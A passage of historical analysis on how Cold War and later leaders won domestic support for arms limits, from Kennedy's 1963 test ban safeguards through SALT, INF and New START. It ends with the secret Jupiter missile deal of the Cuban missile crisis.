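The service chiefs had been a problem for Kennedy since before the talks began. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they recalled concluding in June that a comprehensive ban would be incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for on-site inspection. On 9 July Kennedy discussed their opposition in the Oval Office with McNamara, Vice President Lyndon Johnson and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The conversation was taped, and the Acronym Institute (2007) reported the tape's release.

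The limited treaty was easier for the chiefs to accept, but they still wanted something in return. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August, they said that the Soviet Union was ahead in the most powerful weapons and that the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. Soviet scientists, by contrast, could probably close the American lead in small weapons by testing underground. The chiefs thought that political gains might outweigh these disadvantages, above all a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing. They supported ratification if the government adopted four safeguards:

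1. "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests
2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

All four had appeared in some form in Kennedy's message to the Senate four days earlier, as he pointed out at his news conference. He had either anticipated the chiefs' demands or already heard them.

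The chiefs' most serious reservation was their fear that "a euphoria in the West" would make the United States and its allies less willing to spend money and effort on defence. They did not mention the American University speech, but they were worried about a public that took its message to heart. An appeal to peace may therefore lead generals to demand more in return for their endorsement, even as it wins over voters.

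The costs of some safeguards are easier to trace than others. The table combines Kennedy's report to the press on 20 August with later figures from the journalist I. F. Stone in The New York Review of Books (1970) and from Medalia's study for Congress, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009).

| Safeguard | What Kennedy reported in August 1963 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Underground tests | 97 in the past two years, with more to come | 210 announced tests by April 1970; testing cost more than $200 million a year |
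| Laboratories | He had met the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos | In 1993 Congress set up a programme to preserve weapons expertise without tests |
| Readiness to resume | $22 million allocated and $11 million in contracts for harbour works and other preparations at Johnston Island in the Pacific | President Ford cut it to a "basic capability" in 1976; Congress ended the funding in 1993 |
| Detection | Further recommendations on the way | The Senate divided it into two safeguards in 1990, for monitoring tests and for intelligence |

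Only part of this was new spending. The United States was already testing underground at a rapid pace before anyone asked Kennedy to promise it, so the first safeguard mostly committed him to continue. The larger concession may have been political, because a president who has promised "continuing" underground tests to win one treaty will find it awkward to propose another that bans them. McNamara also told the senators that the United States would more than triple its force of over 500 missiles by 1966, but the administration had set that goal in 1961, so it should not count as a concession made to win votes.

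The chiefs and the senators treated the safeguards as a package, so nobody can match each one to a particular vote, but the order in which people came to support the treaty is fairly clear. General Taylor testified that the chiefs supported it if the safeguards were adequate. Richard Russell, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, suspected that civilians had pressured the chiefs. Taylor denied it, and Russell voted against the treaty anyway. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state and an authority on nuclear weapons, wanted the promises in writing, and the committee adopted his resolution asking for them. He eventually voted for the treaty.

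Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, was the most important senator to win over. He and the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, met Kennedy to ask for assurances. In a letter of 10 September, Kennedy gave them "unqualified and unequivocal" assurances about the safeguards, Cuba, East Germany and peaceful nuclear explosions. Dirksen backed the treaty in a speech the next day. Medalia regards the letter as instrumental in winning Dirksen's support, and with it the Senate's.

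These dealings look much like the ratification premium that Kreps and colleagues describe. In exchange for the endorsement, Kennedy agreed to defence efforts that the treaty did not limit. Jackson insisted on a printed list, which let other senators see what Kennedy had conceded.

### Why eighty senators voted yes

With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so it would have failed only if at least 15 of its supporters had switched sides. Kennedy had expected to need a near miracle, but he won a comfortable majority. Either he had misjudged the Senate or something changed over the summer.

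The economist Jeffrey Sachs, in *How JFK Moved the World Towards Peace*, credits Kennedy's vision, eloquence and political tactics. The Cambridge thesis also gives much of the credit to the campaign, arguing that the campaign made peaceful coexistence with the Soviet Union a popular position. The case for the campaign is stronger than the case for the June speech alone, which drew few letters and came after 34 senators had proposed a partial ban. But the campaign included the safeguards, and total support in the polls changed little while it was under way. Kennedy's rhetoric may have helped most by keeping supporters active and giving senators a respectable reason to vote yes.

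Fear after the Cuban crisis probably added a good deal to support for the test ban. In Harris's survey, 17 percent of the public supported a ban to end the risk of atomic war or stop "world suicide". The crisis had also raised Kennedy's standing, which would have made it harder to portray him as weak. But fear of war could also have led people to want more weapons, and some conservatives did conclude that more were needed.

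Concern about fallout had been building for longer. Scientists had found high levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance, in breast milk. In January 1962, 2,000 women picketed the White House, and Kennedy met them briefly. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) traces the campaign against testing to such fears. Only 10 percent of Harris's respondents gave fallout as their reason, although some of the 16 percent who simply wanted to end tests may have had it in mind. Stone noticed that support for disarmament disappeared once the atmospheric tests stopped, as one would expect if many people had cared more about fallout than about missiles. Senators could promise voters cleaner air without asking them to think better of the Soviet Union.

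The treaty's narrow scope was probably at least as important as any of this. The negotiators in Moscow had started with a comprehensive ban and given it up because they could not agree on how to monitor underground tests. Leaving out underground tests removed the chiefs' strongest objection and much of the public's worry about cheating, since tests in the air are far easier to detect. A later vote suggests how much the scope mattered. In 1999 the Senate rejected a comprehensive ban by 51 votes to 48, even though it came with six updated safeguards. The politics of 1999 were different in many ways, but the safeguards were clearly not enough to save a treaty that also banned underground tests.

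On this evidence, Kennedy made a visible concession, kept it small enough for the military to accept, and gave something in return for the endorsements he still needed. Most of the public supported him by early July at the latest. The speech may have helped win that support, but this explanation has the least direct evidence.

### Whether the safeguards cancelled the restraint

Some supporters of disarmament thought Kennedy had conceded too much. George McGovern, a South Dakota Democrat who voted for the treaty, complained during the Senate debate that the administration had given so many assurances that a casual observer might suppose the treaty's purpose was to "accelerate the arms race".

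Stone argued seven years later that this had more or less happened. He wrote that the administration had sold the treaty to the military and the Senate "not as a victory against the arms race but as a victory in it". Underground testing then helped weapons designers perfect missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, two of the country's main missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. Eastwood similarly calls the treaty the high point of Kennedy's "nuclear salesmanship", because it calmed people's fears for their safety while weapons development went on.

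Stone also believed that the way Washington presented the treaty hurt Khrushchev, who had hoped to freeze or cut military budgets and whose opponents could read McNamara's testimony about a growing American lead. Stone's view that this contributed to Khrushchev's fall in 1964 is speculation, but there was a real risk that a description of the treaty that reassured American senators would convince Soviet hardliners that their side had lost.

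Stone's case rests partly on a doubtful number. After calling the Atomic Energy Commission, he reported that the United States had held 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since. But Eisenhower had counted 42 by 1953, and Kennedy counted 125 in the two years to August 1963, 97 of them underground. The commission may have given Stone a pre-treaty figure that covered only underground tests. On the announced figures, underground testing fell from nearly 50 a year before the treaty to about 32 a year after it, and testing of all kinds fell by almost half. The government did not announce every test, and Stone cited an estimate that the true totals could be up to twice as high. The treaty did little to slow the improvement of weapons, but these figures are not evidence that it sped up testing.

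Kennedy said openly in his message of 8 August that the treaty would inhibit the arms race without prohibiting it, and that underground testing would continue. Stone's suggestion that the public could not have guessed what was coming is therefore also too strong. McNamara told the senators that a properly inspected comprehensive ban would preserve the American lead better than the limited treaty would, so the administration was not using the limited treaty to avoid a wider one.

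Defenders of the treaty can also point out that the two superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China continued for years. The National Security Archive calls this a significant success for public health, but it also concludes that the treaty helped both countries develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The safeguards therefore took away almost none of the treaty's benefit in reducing fallout, but the treaty did little to end the arms race. As underground testing improved, the Johnston Island preparations lost much of their purpose. Thirty years after Kennedy promised to maintain the ability to resume atmospheric tests, the United States gave it up, and the ban on those tests remained in force.

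## Arms limits defended in public, from Khrushchev to Obama

Kennedy won the test ban treaty with a speech, a public campaign and promises to the generals, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. His case alone can't show which of these he needed. Comparing several leaders helps a little, because Khrushchev, Nixon, Jimmy Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Obama all announced arms limits openly but had different reputations, arguments and results.

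### Khrushchev's rockets

On 14 January 1960 Khrushchev asked the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, to cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men, a third of their strength, whatever other countries did. He asked the deputies whether this was "somewhat careless", then appealed to their confidence in Soviet weapons. He argued that a country's defence now depended on firepower rather than the number of men in uniform. He said Soviet nuclear rockets could wipe any attacker "off the face of the earth", and scientists were developing "an incredible weapon".

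Khrushchev had made the same case in private five weeks earlier. In *Khrushchev Memorandum to CC CPSU Presidium* (1959), he told the party's ruling committee that it made no sense to pay for both rockets and a huge army, and that Soviet prestige "would grow enormously" if they cut the army. He also argued that if Western countries kept their big armies, the expense would slow their economies, which would help the Soviet Union. By this reasoning the cut was hardly a concession, because the Soviet Union would gain even if nobody else followed.

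American analysts mostly agreed that the troop cut was sensible. According to the CIA's *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960), the discharged men would virtually solve a labour shortage that threatened the Soviet economic plan. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, made a similar point about the civilian economy, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 433d NSC Meeting*. The CIA thought total military spending would probably still rise slightly, because new weapons would cost more than the cut saved. Khrushchev publicly derided the idea that he needed the savings, although in his memorandum he had welcomed the relief to the budget.

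Khrushchev also told the deputies that the Soviet armed forces then numbered 3,623,000, the first time a Soviet leader had publicly disclosed their size. American intelligence had estimated 4,265,000. After reviewing the evidence, analysts accepted his number as substantially correct in *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR*, an estimate published by the State Department, which meant that the promised cut would be a real reduction.

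Officers had the most to lose. About 250,000 were due to leave, and most would lose income, pension rights and social rank, according to Time's *The Fellow Traveler* (1960). Nearly two-thirds of the officers discharged in earlier cuts had become ordinary workers. Khrushchev promised to find them jobs. During a sleigh ride that January, he told the American ambassador that he had needed "all of his authority" to persuade the military, as the ambassador reported in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

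The military adopted Khrushchev's argument in public. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, told officers in Moscow that the cuts would "in no way reduce their might", according to The Press' *Soviet Strength "Not Reduced"* (1960). But the CIA (1960) found in a report that April that military spokesmen accepted the primacy of rockets while qualifying other parts of the new doctrine. Officers who accepted the argument about firepower could still object to losing their pensions.

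The Supreme Soviet approved everything the leadership proposed, so its vote for the cut is not evidence of whether anyone opposed it. On 8 July 1961 Khrushchev suspended the reductions and blamed a Western military build-up over Berlin, according to *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*, on the retrospective blog Real Time 1960s. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, date the end of his wider policy of détente to the collapse of the 1960 Paris summit. The generals may have helped to stop the cut, but their case against it had become much stronger because of these events.

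The appeal to rockets also depended on a lead that did not exist. In early 1960 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. A later CIA study called the Soviet decisions to put missiles in Cuba and then remove them "tacit admissions" of strategic inferiority. It also suggested that Soviet military morale was then at its lowest since the troop cut was announced.

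### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. Historians often attribute the decision to the weapons' low military value. The weapons acted slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Nixon gave the public a different reason. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He presented the renunciation as a contribution to peace. The two explanations overlap, since a weapon that might infect the army using it has little military use. But if Nixon had called the weapons useless, critics could have replied that he was giving up nothing, and he would have lost some of the credit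 for restraint.

Nixon also presented the decision as careful management. He said it followed the first thorough review of the subject at presidential level and was based on facts instead of fears. He briefed the leaders of Congress and of its foreign affairs and military committees the same morning. For anyone worried about Soviet cheating, the written version, the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), included a promise that intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. Research on defences such as vaccines would continue.

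These assurances conceded little, and critics received little else. Nixon could make the renunciation without a vote, but he needed the Senate's approval for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war. This time, senators who favoured arms control objected that he had exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The Senate approved the protocol only in December 1974, after President Gerald Ford had agreed to restrict both.

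Nixon gave up weapons that the military could do without and at first kept the ones it was using. This was still restraint, because the country had stocks to destroy and a programme to close. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 but went on to build a huge secret programme. If Americans had known about it, they would have found Nixon's assurance about intelligence much harder to believe.

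### SALT for a hawk and for a dove

Nixon and Carter each signed an agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Kreps and colleagues chose these two agreements because they are the closest thing to a fair comparison between a hawk and a dove during the Cold War. Both agreements limited long-range nuclear forces, and both presidents faced the same rival and some of the same senators.

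The first set of agreements, in 1972, consisted of a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on building new missile launchers. The freeze had an obvious political weakness because it left the Soviet Union with more launchers, although the United States had better technology. In January 1972 the White House heard that no more than twenty senators were likely to oppose the agreements, and only two did.

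To sell arms limits to influential conservatives, Nixon asked his aide Alexander Haig to tell them that "the President is not being taken in" and that the military was fully behind him. Nixon was offering his own reputation and the generals' support as reasons not to worry about the terms, which neither claim described.

The Joint Chiefs asked the administration to invest in the new Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. It agreed, but Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what the chiefs had asked. Senator Henry Jackson, who had insisted on written safeguards in 1963, obtained an amendment calling for equal numbers in any later treaty. Haig expected the Republican right to cause difficulties but thought it had "nowhere else to go".

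Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty set the equal ceilings that Jackson had demanded, and the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 missiles or bombers to meet them. Carter defended it in terms much like Kennedy's, telling the public that it was no favour to the Soviet Union and did not rely on trust. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Carter's record made him easy to attack. In his inaugural address he called the elimination of all nuclear weapons "our ultimate goal". He then cancelled the B-1 bomber and signed a treaty returning the Panama Canal to Panama. After the 1978 elections Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that SALT II needed votes from 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

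Carter at first struggled to find someone to endorse the SALT II treaty. To please Senator Henry Jackson, the administration had let one of his protégés, General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs in the negotiations, but Rowny resigned just before the signing. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to run for president and came out against the treaty on 27 June. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military affairs.

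Nunn wanted more defence spending in return for supporting the treaty. He and two colleagues called for the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. After five years, a budget growing by 5 percent a year is about 10 percent larger than one growing by 3. Carter resisted through the summer. He later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises from him.

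Carter also risked losing votes on the left if he met Nunn's demands. George McGovern, who had complained about the safeguards in 1963, joined two other senators in urging Carter not to violate the spirit of the treaty by building more of the weapons it didn't limit.

Carter made a partial concession in October, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November. On 12 December he announced an increase of around 4 percent. Nunn was still not satisfied, and five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about the "ongoing slippage" in America's military position. At the end of the month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in January Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. (Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, then observed its limits for years.)

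Kreps and colleagues read this as a near success. They argue that a dove could have won ratification through concessions, but that the Soviet Union's behaviour made the necessary concessions too great. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who concluded that the Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August. By the end of that month, a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had become public, and in November Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage.

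SALT II plausibly came close to ratification, but this is unproven because the Senate never voted on it. Nunn was only said to be leaning towards ratification, and his December letter suggests that Carter had not met his demands. It is also unclear how much of the December increase in defence spending was meant to win votes for the treaty. Carter announced the increase five weeks into the hostage crisis, when a president might well have raised spending even with no treaty before the Senate.

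### Reagan, Bush and a retreating rival

In January 1984 Reagan, until then the most confrontational president in decades, began to speak differently about the Soviet Union. He told Congress that "a nuclear war cannot be won, and must never be fought", a line that Craig and Radchenko quote. He defended the arms build-up of his first term, arguing that it had restored American strength and so made negotiation possible.

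The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Reagan liked to repeat a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", which addressed the fear of cheating that had worried so many Americans in 1963. The treaty supported the slogan by allowing inspectors from each country to visit the other's sites.

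The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988. The next day, in a column that Goldfien quotes, Russell Baker of the *New York Times* asked why it took "conservative Red-baiters in the White House" to improve relations with Communists. Some conservatives were furious, and the activist Howard Phillips called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda, but only four Republican senators and one Democrat voted against the treaty.

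Reagan made no obvious concessions in return for those votes. Hawks had already received years of higher military spending, and he had refused to trade away his missile defence programme at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. These could be seen as concessions made in advance, but he had not spent that money to win votes for a treaty. The treaty's terms helped win the votes, as did his reputation. Reagan had proposed banning these missiles in 1981, and the Soviet Union accepted a version of that offer under which it gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

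Bush gave up American weapons without a treaty. In a televised address on 27 September 1991, he announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, mainly artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. These steps covered several thousand warheads.

Bush mostly argued that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe, the main reason for keeping short-range nuclear weapons there, was no longer a realistic threat. He kept air-delivered nuclear bombs in Europe and asked Congress to fully fund the B-2 bomber and missile defences. He could withdraw the weapons without a vote in Congress, and he met little opposition. Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later.

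The country was visibly giving up a whole class of weapons, but those weapons had lost most of their purpose, so it is hard to call the speech a triumph of framing. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved that summer. In August, Soviet hardliners had failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the attempt made Americans worry more about who controlled Soviet warheads than about matching their number. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already wanted to get rid of nuclear artillery. In 1981, the same speech would probably have been a political disaster for any president.

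### Obama's expensive treaty

Obama had some reason to expect an easy vote on New START. In March 2003 the Senate had unanimously approved George W. Bush's Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) with Russia. SORT limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. New START lowered the limit to 1,550 but counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts it required smaller cuts. Kreps and colleagues chose these two treaties as their second pair.

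SORT was easier to criticise because it had no inspection system of its own. Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Bush administration replied that inspections under an older treaty were sufficient and that relations with Russia were good. Kerry's side proposed stronger verification, lost by 50 votes to 45, and still voted for the treaty.

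Republicans questioned New START's inspections and its effects on missile defence. Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican whip, said of the Russians that "they get everything out of it". Much of the criticism was about Obama himself. He had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Senator Jeff Sessions argued that nobody with such a philosophy could negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked for Obama's National Security Council, thought Obama could not tell the senators "trust us", as Bush could have.

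Obama sought Senate support for the New START treaty with money and assurances. When he submitted it in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. He also wrote to the Senate that the treaty placed no limits on missile defence and that "we are proceeding apace" with a system in Europe.

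The administration intended most of the money to win Kyl's support, but he refused to back the treaty, although officials had contacted him at least thirty times in fifteen months. The administration kept its funding offer in place and won the endorsement of another Republican, Senator Bob Corker of Tennessee. It also had public support from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and from Republican former secretaries of state who had served the party's previous five presidents. On 22 December the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds, with thirteen Republicans voting in favor.

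The $85 billion overstates what the treaty cost Obama, because he agreed that the complex needed modernising and would have spent part of the money anyway. If, for example, he would have spent $70 billion without a treaty, the treaty added $15 billion. Kreps and colleagues note that he described the funding as more than he preferred, but they can't say how much more.

### Fifteen treaties

The pattern in these pairs also appears in the Senate's votes on other treaties with Moscow. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen agreements since 1945, nine signed by Republican presidents and six by Democrats. All nine of the Republicans' agreements eventually won approval, as did four of the Democrats'. The exceptions were SALT II and the comprehensive test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.

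That difference could easily be luck. If the two failures had been distributed among the treaties at random, both would have been treaties signed by Democrats about one time in seven (15 of the 105 possible pairs). The margins differ more clearly. Every treaty that a Republican signed won at least 94 percent of the votes cast. Of the five treaties signed by Democrats that reached a vote, only the one on outer space won more than 85 percent.

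The breakdown by party suggests a simpler explanation than trust in hawks. At least 96 percent of Democratic senators who voted supported each treaty that a Republican president had signed. Among treaties signed by Democratic presidents, 76 percent of Republicans who voted supported the 1963 test ban, 32 percent supported New START and 7 percent supported the comprehensive ban. A Republican president could count on nearly all the Democrats, who wanted arms control whoever negotiated it, so he needed only a share of his own party. A Democratic president had to win over Republican senators who disliked both him and the policy.

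This coalition advantage would exist even if nobody inferred anything from a president's reputation. Kreps and colleagues also have some evidence that people do make such inferences, since McFaul and Sessions both spoke about whether senators could trust Obama's judgement. But we cannot tell from the votes whether senators acted out of hawkish conviction or party loyalty.

Their measure of hawkishness is also rough, because they place senators and presidents on a scale built from voting records on all kinds of issues. On that scale Nunn falls slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would have decided the matter, although their theory is mostly about endorsers who are more hawkish than their colleagues. The historical record suggests Nunn was a hawk on defence, so his position on the scale is probably wrong.

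The Republican record is perfect, but approval was sometimes slow. Two treaties limiting underground tests, signed in 1974 and 1976, were not approved until 1990.

### Reputation, wording, payment and events

| Leader and limit | Reputation | Main public argument | What critics received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev, troops, 1960 | Mixed | Rockets have replaced soldiers | Promises of jobs for officers | Suspended in 1961 |
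| Nixon, biological weapons, 1969 | Hawk | The weapons are uncontrollable | Defensive research and intelligence monitoring | No vote on the renunciation |
| Carter, SALT II, 1979 | Dove | The treaty serves American interests | Defence growth of about 4 percent | Shelved in 1980 |
| Reagan, INF, 1987 | Hawk | Strength made a verified deal possible | Nothing specific | Approved 93–5 |
| Bush, short-range weapons, 1991 | Moderate hawk | The threat has shrunk | Requests for bombers and missile defence | No vote; Moscow reciprocated |
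| Obama, New START, 2010 | Dove | The treaty leaves missile defence free | About $85 billion for the weapons complex | Approved 71–26 |

Reputation is the easiest of these influences to separate from wording. Carter and Reagan both argued that a treaty served American interests and that the country need not trust Moscow to keep it. Reagan's treaty won 93 Senate votes, while Carter's never came to a vote. If the argument itself had been the main influence, the results should have been closer. The SORT comparison also suggests that reputation mattered, because the Senate accepted thin reassurances from Bush and demanded much more from Obama.

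The effect of wording is much harder to isolate. That would take two leaders with similar reputations who offered similar terms and payments but described them differently, and no two leaders here fit. Khrushchev and Bush come closest to showing what a description needs to hold up. Both told their countries that some forces had become unnecessary. Bush's claim held up because the Soviet threat had shrunk, while Khrushchev's depended on missiles he did not have and a calm in Europe that did not last.

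The effects of payment and reputation are hard to separate. Dovish presidents paid more, as the theory of the ratification premium predicts, but they also proposed treaties to more hostile senators. New START is the best evidence that payment matters, but even there Obama gathered endorsements while he was raising his offer. Neither the money nor the advice of former Republican secretaries of state persuaded Senator Kyl. SALT II shows only that a large payment may not be enough.

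Differences in Moscow's behaviour make all of these comparisons less certain. The hawks in the table who dealt with Moscow did so while it was retreating, whereas Carter dealt with it while it was advancing, and Obama sought votes two years after Russia had invaded Georgia. If Soviet troops had marched into a neighbouring country in December 1987, I suspect Reagan would have lost some Republican votes but kept most of the Democrats. Carter had no comparable support from the other party.

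### Limits that leaders never announced

All six of these leaders thought they could withstand the political damage from announcing a limit. The table omits leaders who expected worse damage, as well as larger concessions that these six decided not to try. In 1972, for example, Nixon did not pursue a ban on missiles with several separately aimed warheads, partly because the Joint Chiefs would not support one. Such a ban might have been the most valuable limit of the decade, but it does not appear in lists of treaties or counts of Senate votes.

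Ford inherited the SALT talks and left a nearly complete agreement for Carter. In 1976, while Reagan was challenging him from the right for the Republican nomination, Ford let the negotiations stall. As he retreated from arms control, he also stopped using the word "détente" and began to speak of "peace through strength". Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification of the comprehensive test ban, but after the fight over New START he never asked the Senate for a vote.

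The same problem distorts estimates of the premium. Suppose three treaties would cost a president $20 billion, $80 billion and $200 billion in extra defence spending, and the president will pay at most $100 billion. Historians will find two ratified treaties with an average premium of $50 billion, although the average for all three was $100 billion. Kreps and colleagues chose their cases from signed treaties, so they could observe only premiums that a president had at least considered paying.

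The bias may differ between hawks and doves. If doves expect trouble and so sign only their safest deals, comparing signed treaties will understate their disadvantage. A hawkish president who dislikes arms control may also be selective, signing only treaties that heavily favour the country, as the INF Treaty did. The large majorities that follow may then reflect the terms more than the president's reputation.

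Advisers' private forecasts partly get around this problem. In January 1972, an adviser warned of up to twenty hostile senators, but the actual count was two, which suggests that something reduced the opposition that spring. It might have been Nixon's message to conservatives, the submarines, or the goodwill that followed his trips to Beijing and Moscow. The adviser might also have guessed high out of caution, since overestimating opposition gets an adviser in much less trouble than underestimating it.

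## Concessions kept secret or disguised

A leader who expects a limit to cause too much trouble at home can shelve it, as Ford and Obama did, or make the concession anyway and keep people from recognising it.

Suppose a president agrees with a rival to remove 100 missiles from a base. The president could frame the concession by announcing the agreement and saying that the country is strong enough to do without the missiles. The public would then know about the concession and be asked to accept it. The president could instead conceal the concession by keeping the agreement secret, so that the public never considers whether to accept it. Or the president could disguise the concession by announcing that the air force is retiring 100 old missiles to save money. Everyone could then see the missiles leave, but the president would have presented their removal as something other than a concession.

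If a newspaper printed the agreement, a president who had openly presented it as a sign of strength would lose nothing, because people already knew about it, but a president who had hidden or disguised it would have to defend both the concession and the deception.

### The night of 27 October 1962

In October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he ordered a naval blockade. On Friday 26 October Khrushchev implied in a letter that he would withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade the island. On Saturday morning he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, a member of NATO. That day Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, killing the pilot, and pressure on Kennedy to bomb or invade increased.

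That evening, after a long meeting of his senior advisers, Kennedy took a smaller group into his office. The National Security Archive has published the participants' accounts, which differ even on how many people were there. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, listed nine: the president, his brother Robert (the attorney general), Rusk, McNamara, Sorensen, Bundy and the officials George Ball, Roswell Gilpatric and Llewellyn Thompson. Sorensen remembered six and Rusk named five. Vice President Lyndon Johnson is not on Bundy's list.

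Rusk suggested a way to answer both of Khrushchev's letters. President Kennedy would accept Friday's terms in writing, and Robert Kennedy would tell Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey too. By Bundy's account, the group quickly agreed and decided to tell nobody outside the room. Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance would void it.

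Robert Kennedy and Ambassador Dobrynin met alone at the Justice Department at about 7:45. According to the report Dobrynin sent to Moscow that night, *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Kennedy began by warning that the military wanted to return fire if anyone shot at American planes again. He said the government was determined to get rid of the missile bases, and would bomb them if necessary. If it did, the Soviet Union would surely retaliate in Europe, and millions would die. He offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba.

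When Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey, Robert Kennedy replied that if they were the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. The greatest difficulty, he said, was "the public discussion of the issue". NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there, and announcing their removal unilaterally would "seriously tear apart NATO". Removal would take four to five months, and the president could say nothing about it in public. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum".

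On Sunday Khrushchev announced over the radio that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. He also wrote privately to President Kennedy to confirm the arrangement on Turkey. Robert Kennedy handed that letter back on 30 October. He confirmed the understanding but refused to put it in writing, according to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962). He said that such a letter "could cause irreparable harm to my political career" if it ever surfaced. He argued that the Soviets could trust an oral promise because the president had already kept one, to withdraw American soldiers from Thailand.

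Robert Kennedy gave NATO as the reason for secrecy on Saturday and his own career as a reason on Tuesday. The second explanation is probably more revealing, since an official has little reason to invent a selfish motive, but both could easily have been true.

The secret promise was useful to Khrushchev because he had few people to convince. Sorensen later said that Kennedy wanted to give Khrushchev something to tell his colleagues on the party's ruling committee. A leader who had to persuade voters would have gained much less from a promise he could not mention publicly.

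### The public story

Kennedy began misleading people within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast, when he telephoned his three living predecessors. He told Truman that "we rejected" the demand about Turkey, and gave Eisenhower and Herbert Hoover much the same impression. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) recounts the calls from Kennedy's secret recordings.

In early December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, who were both close to Kennedy. It quoted Rusk's remark that the two countries had been "eyeball to eyeball" and "the other fellow just blinked". Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had proposed trading American bases for Cuban ones, and Kennedy had just made such a trade himself. The article nevertheless quoted an unnamed official as saying that Stevenson had "wanted a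 Munich" because he had proposed the trade.

The unnamed official was apparently Kennedy. The historian Gregg Herken concluded that the president had pencilled the line about Munich into a draft. No one can check the page, because Alsop returned the manuscript to Kennedy and later wrote that it had "been reduced to ashes". The evidence, reprinted in Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), consists of letters between Alsop and his editor and the recollection of Alsop's son. But in the letters, which date from 1964, Alsop wrote that he would be "run out of town" if he even hinted that Kennedy was involved.

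Kennedy kept the exchange secret, but anyone could learn that the Jupiter missiles had left Turkey in April 1963, so his officials needed another explanation to disguise the concession. Bundy recalled saying that the crisis had convinced Kennedy that he did not want the missiles there, an explanation Bundy called "accurate—if incomplete".

### How the secret came out

| Year | Source | What readers could learn |
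|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* | He and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters, supposedly without a bargain |
| 1974 | Second volume of Khrushchev's memoirs | Kennedy had promised to remove the Jupiters "in exchange" |
| 1987 | First transcripts of Kennedy's White House tapes | Kennedy had seriously considered a trade |
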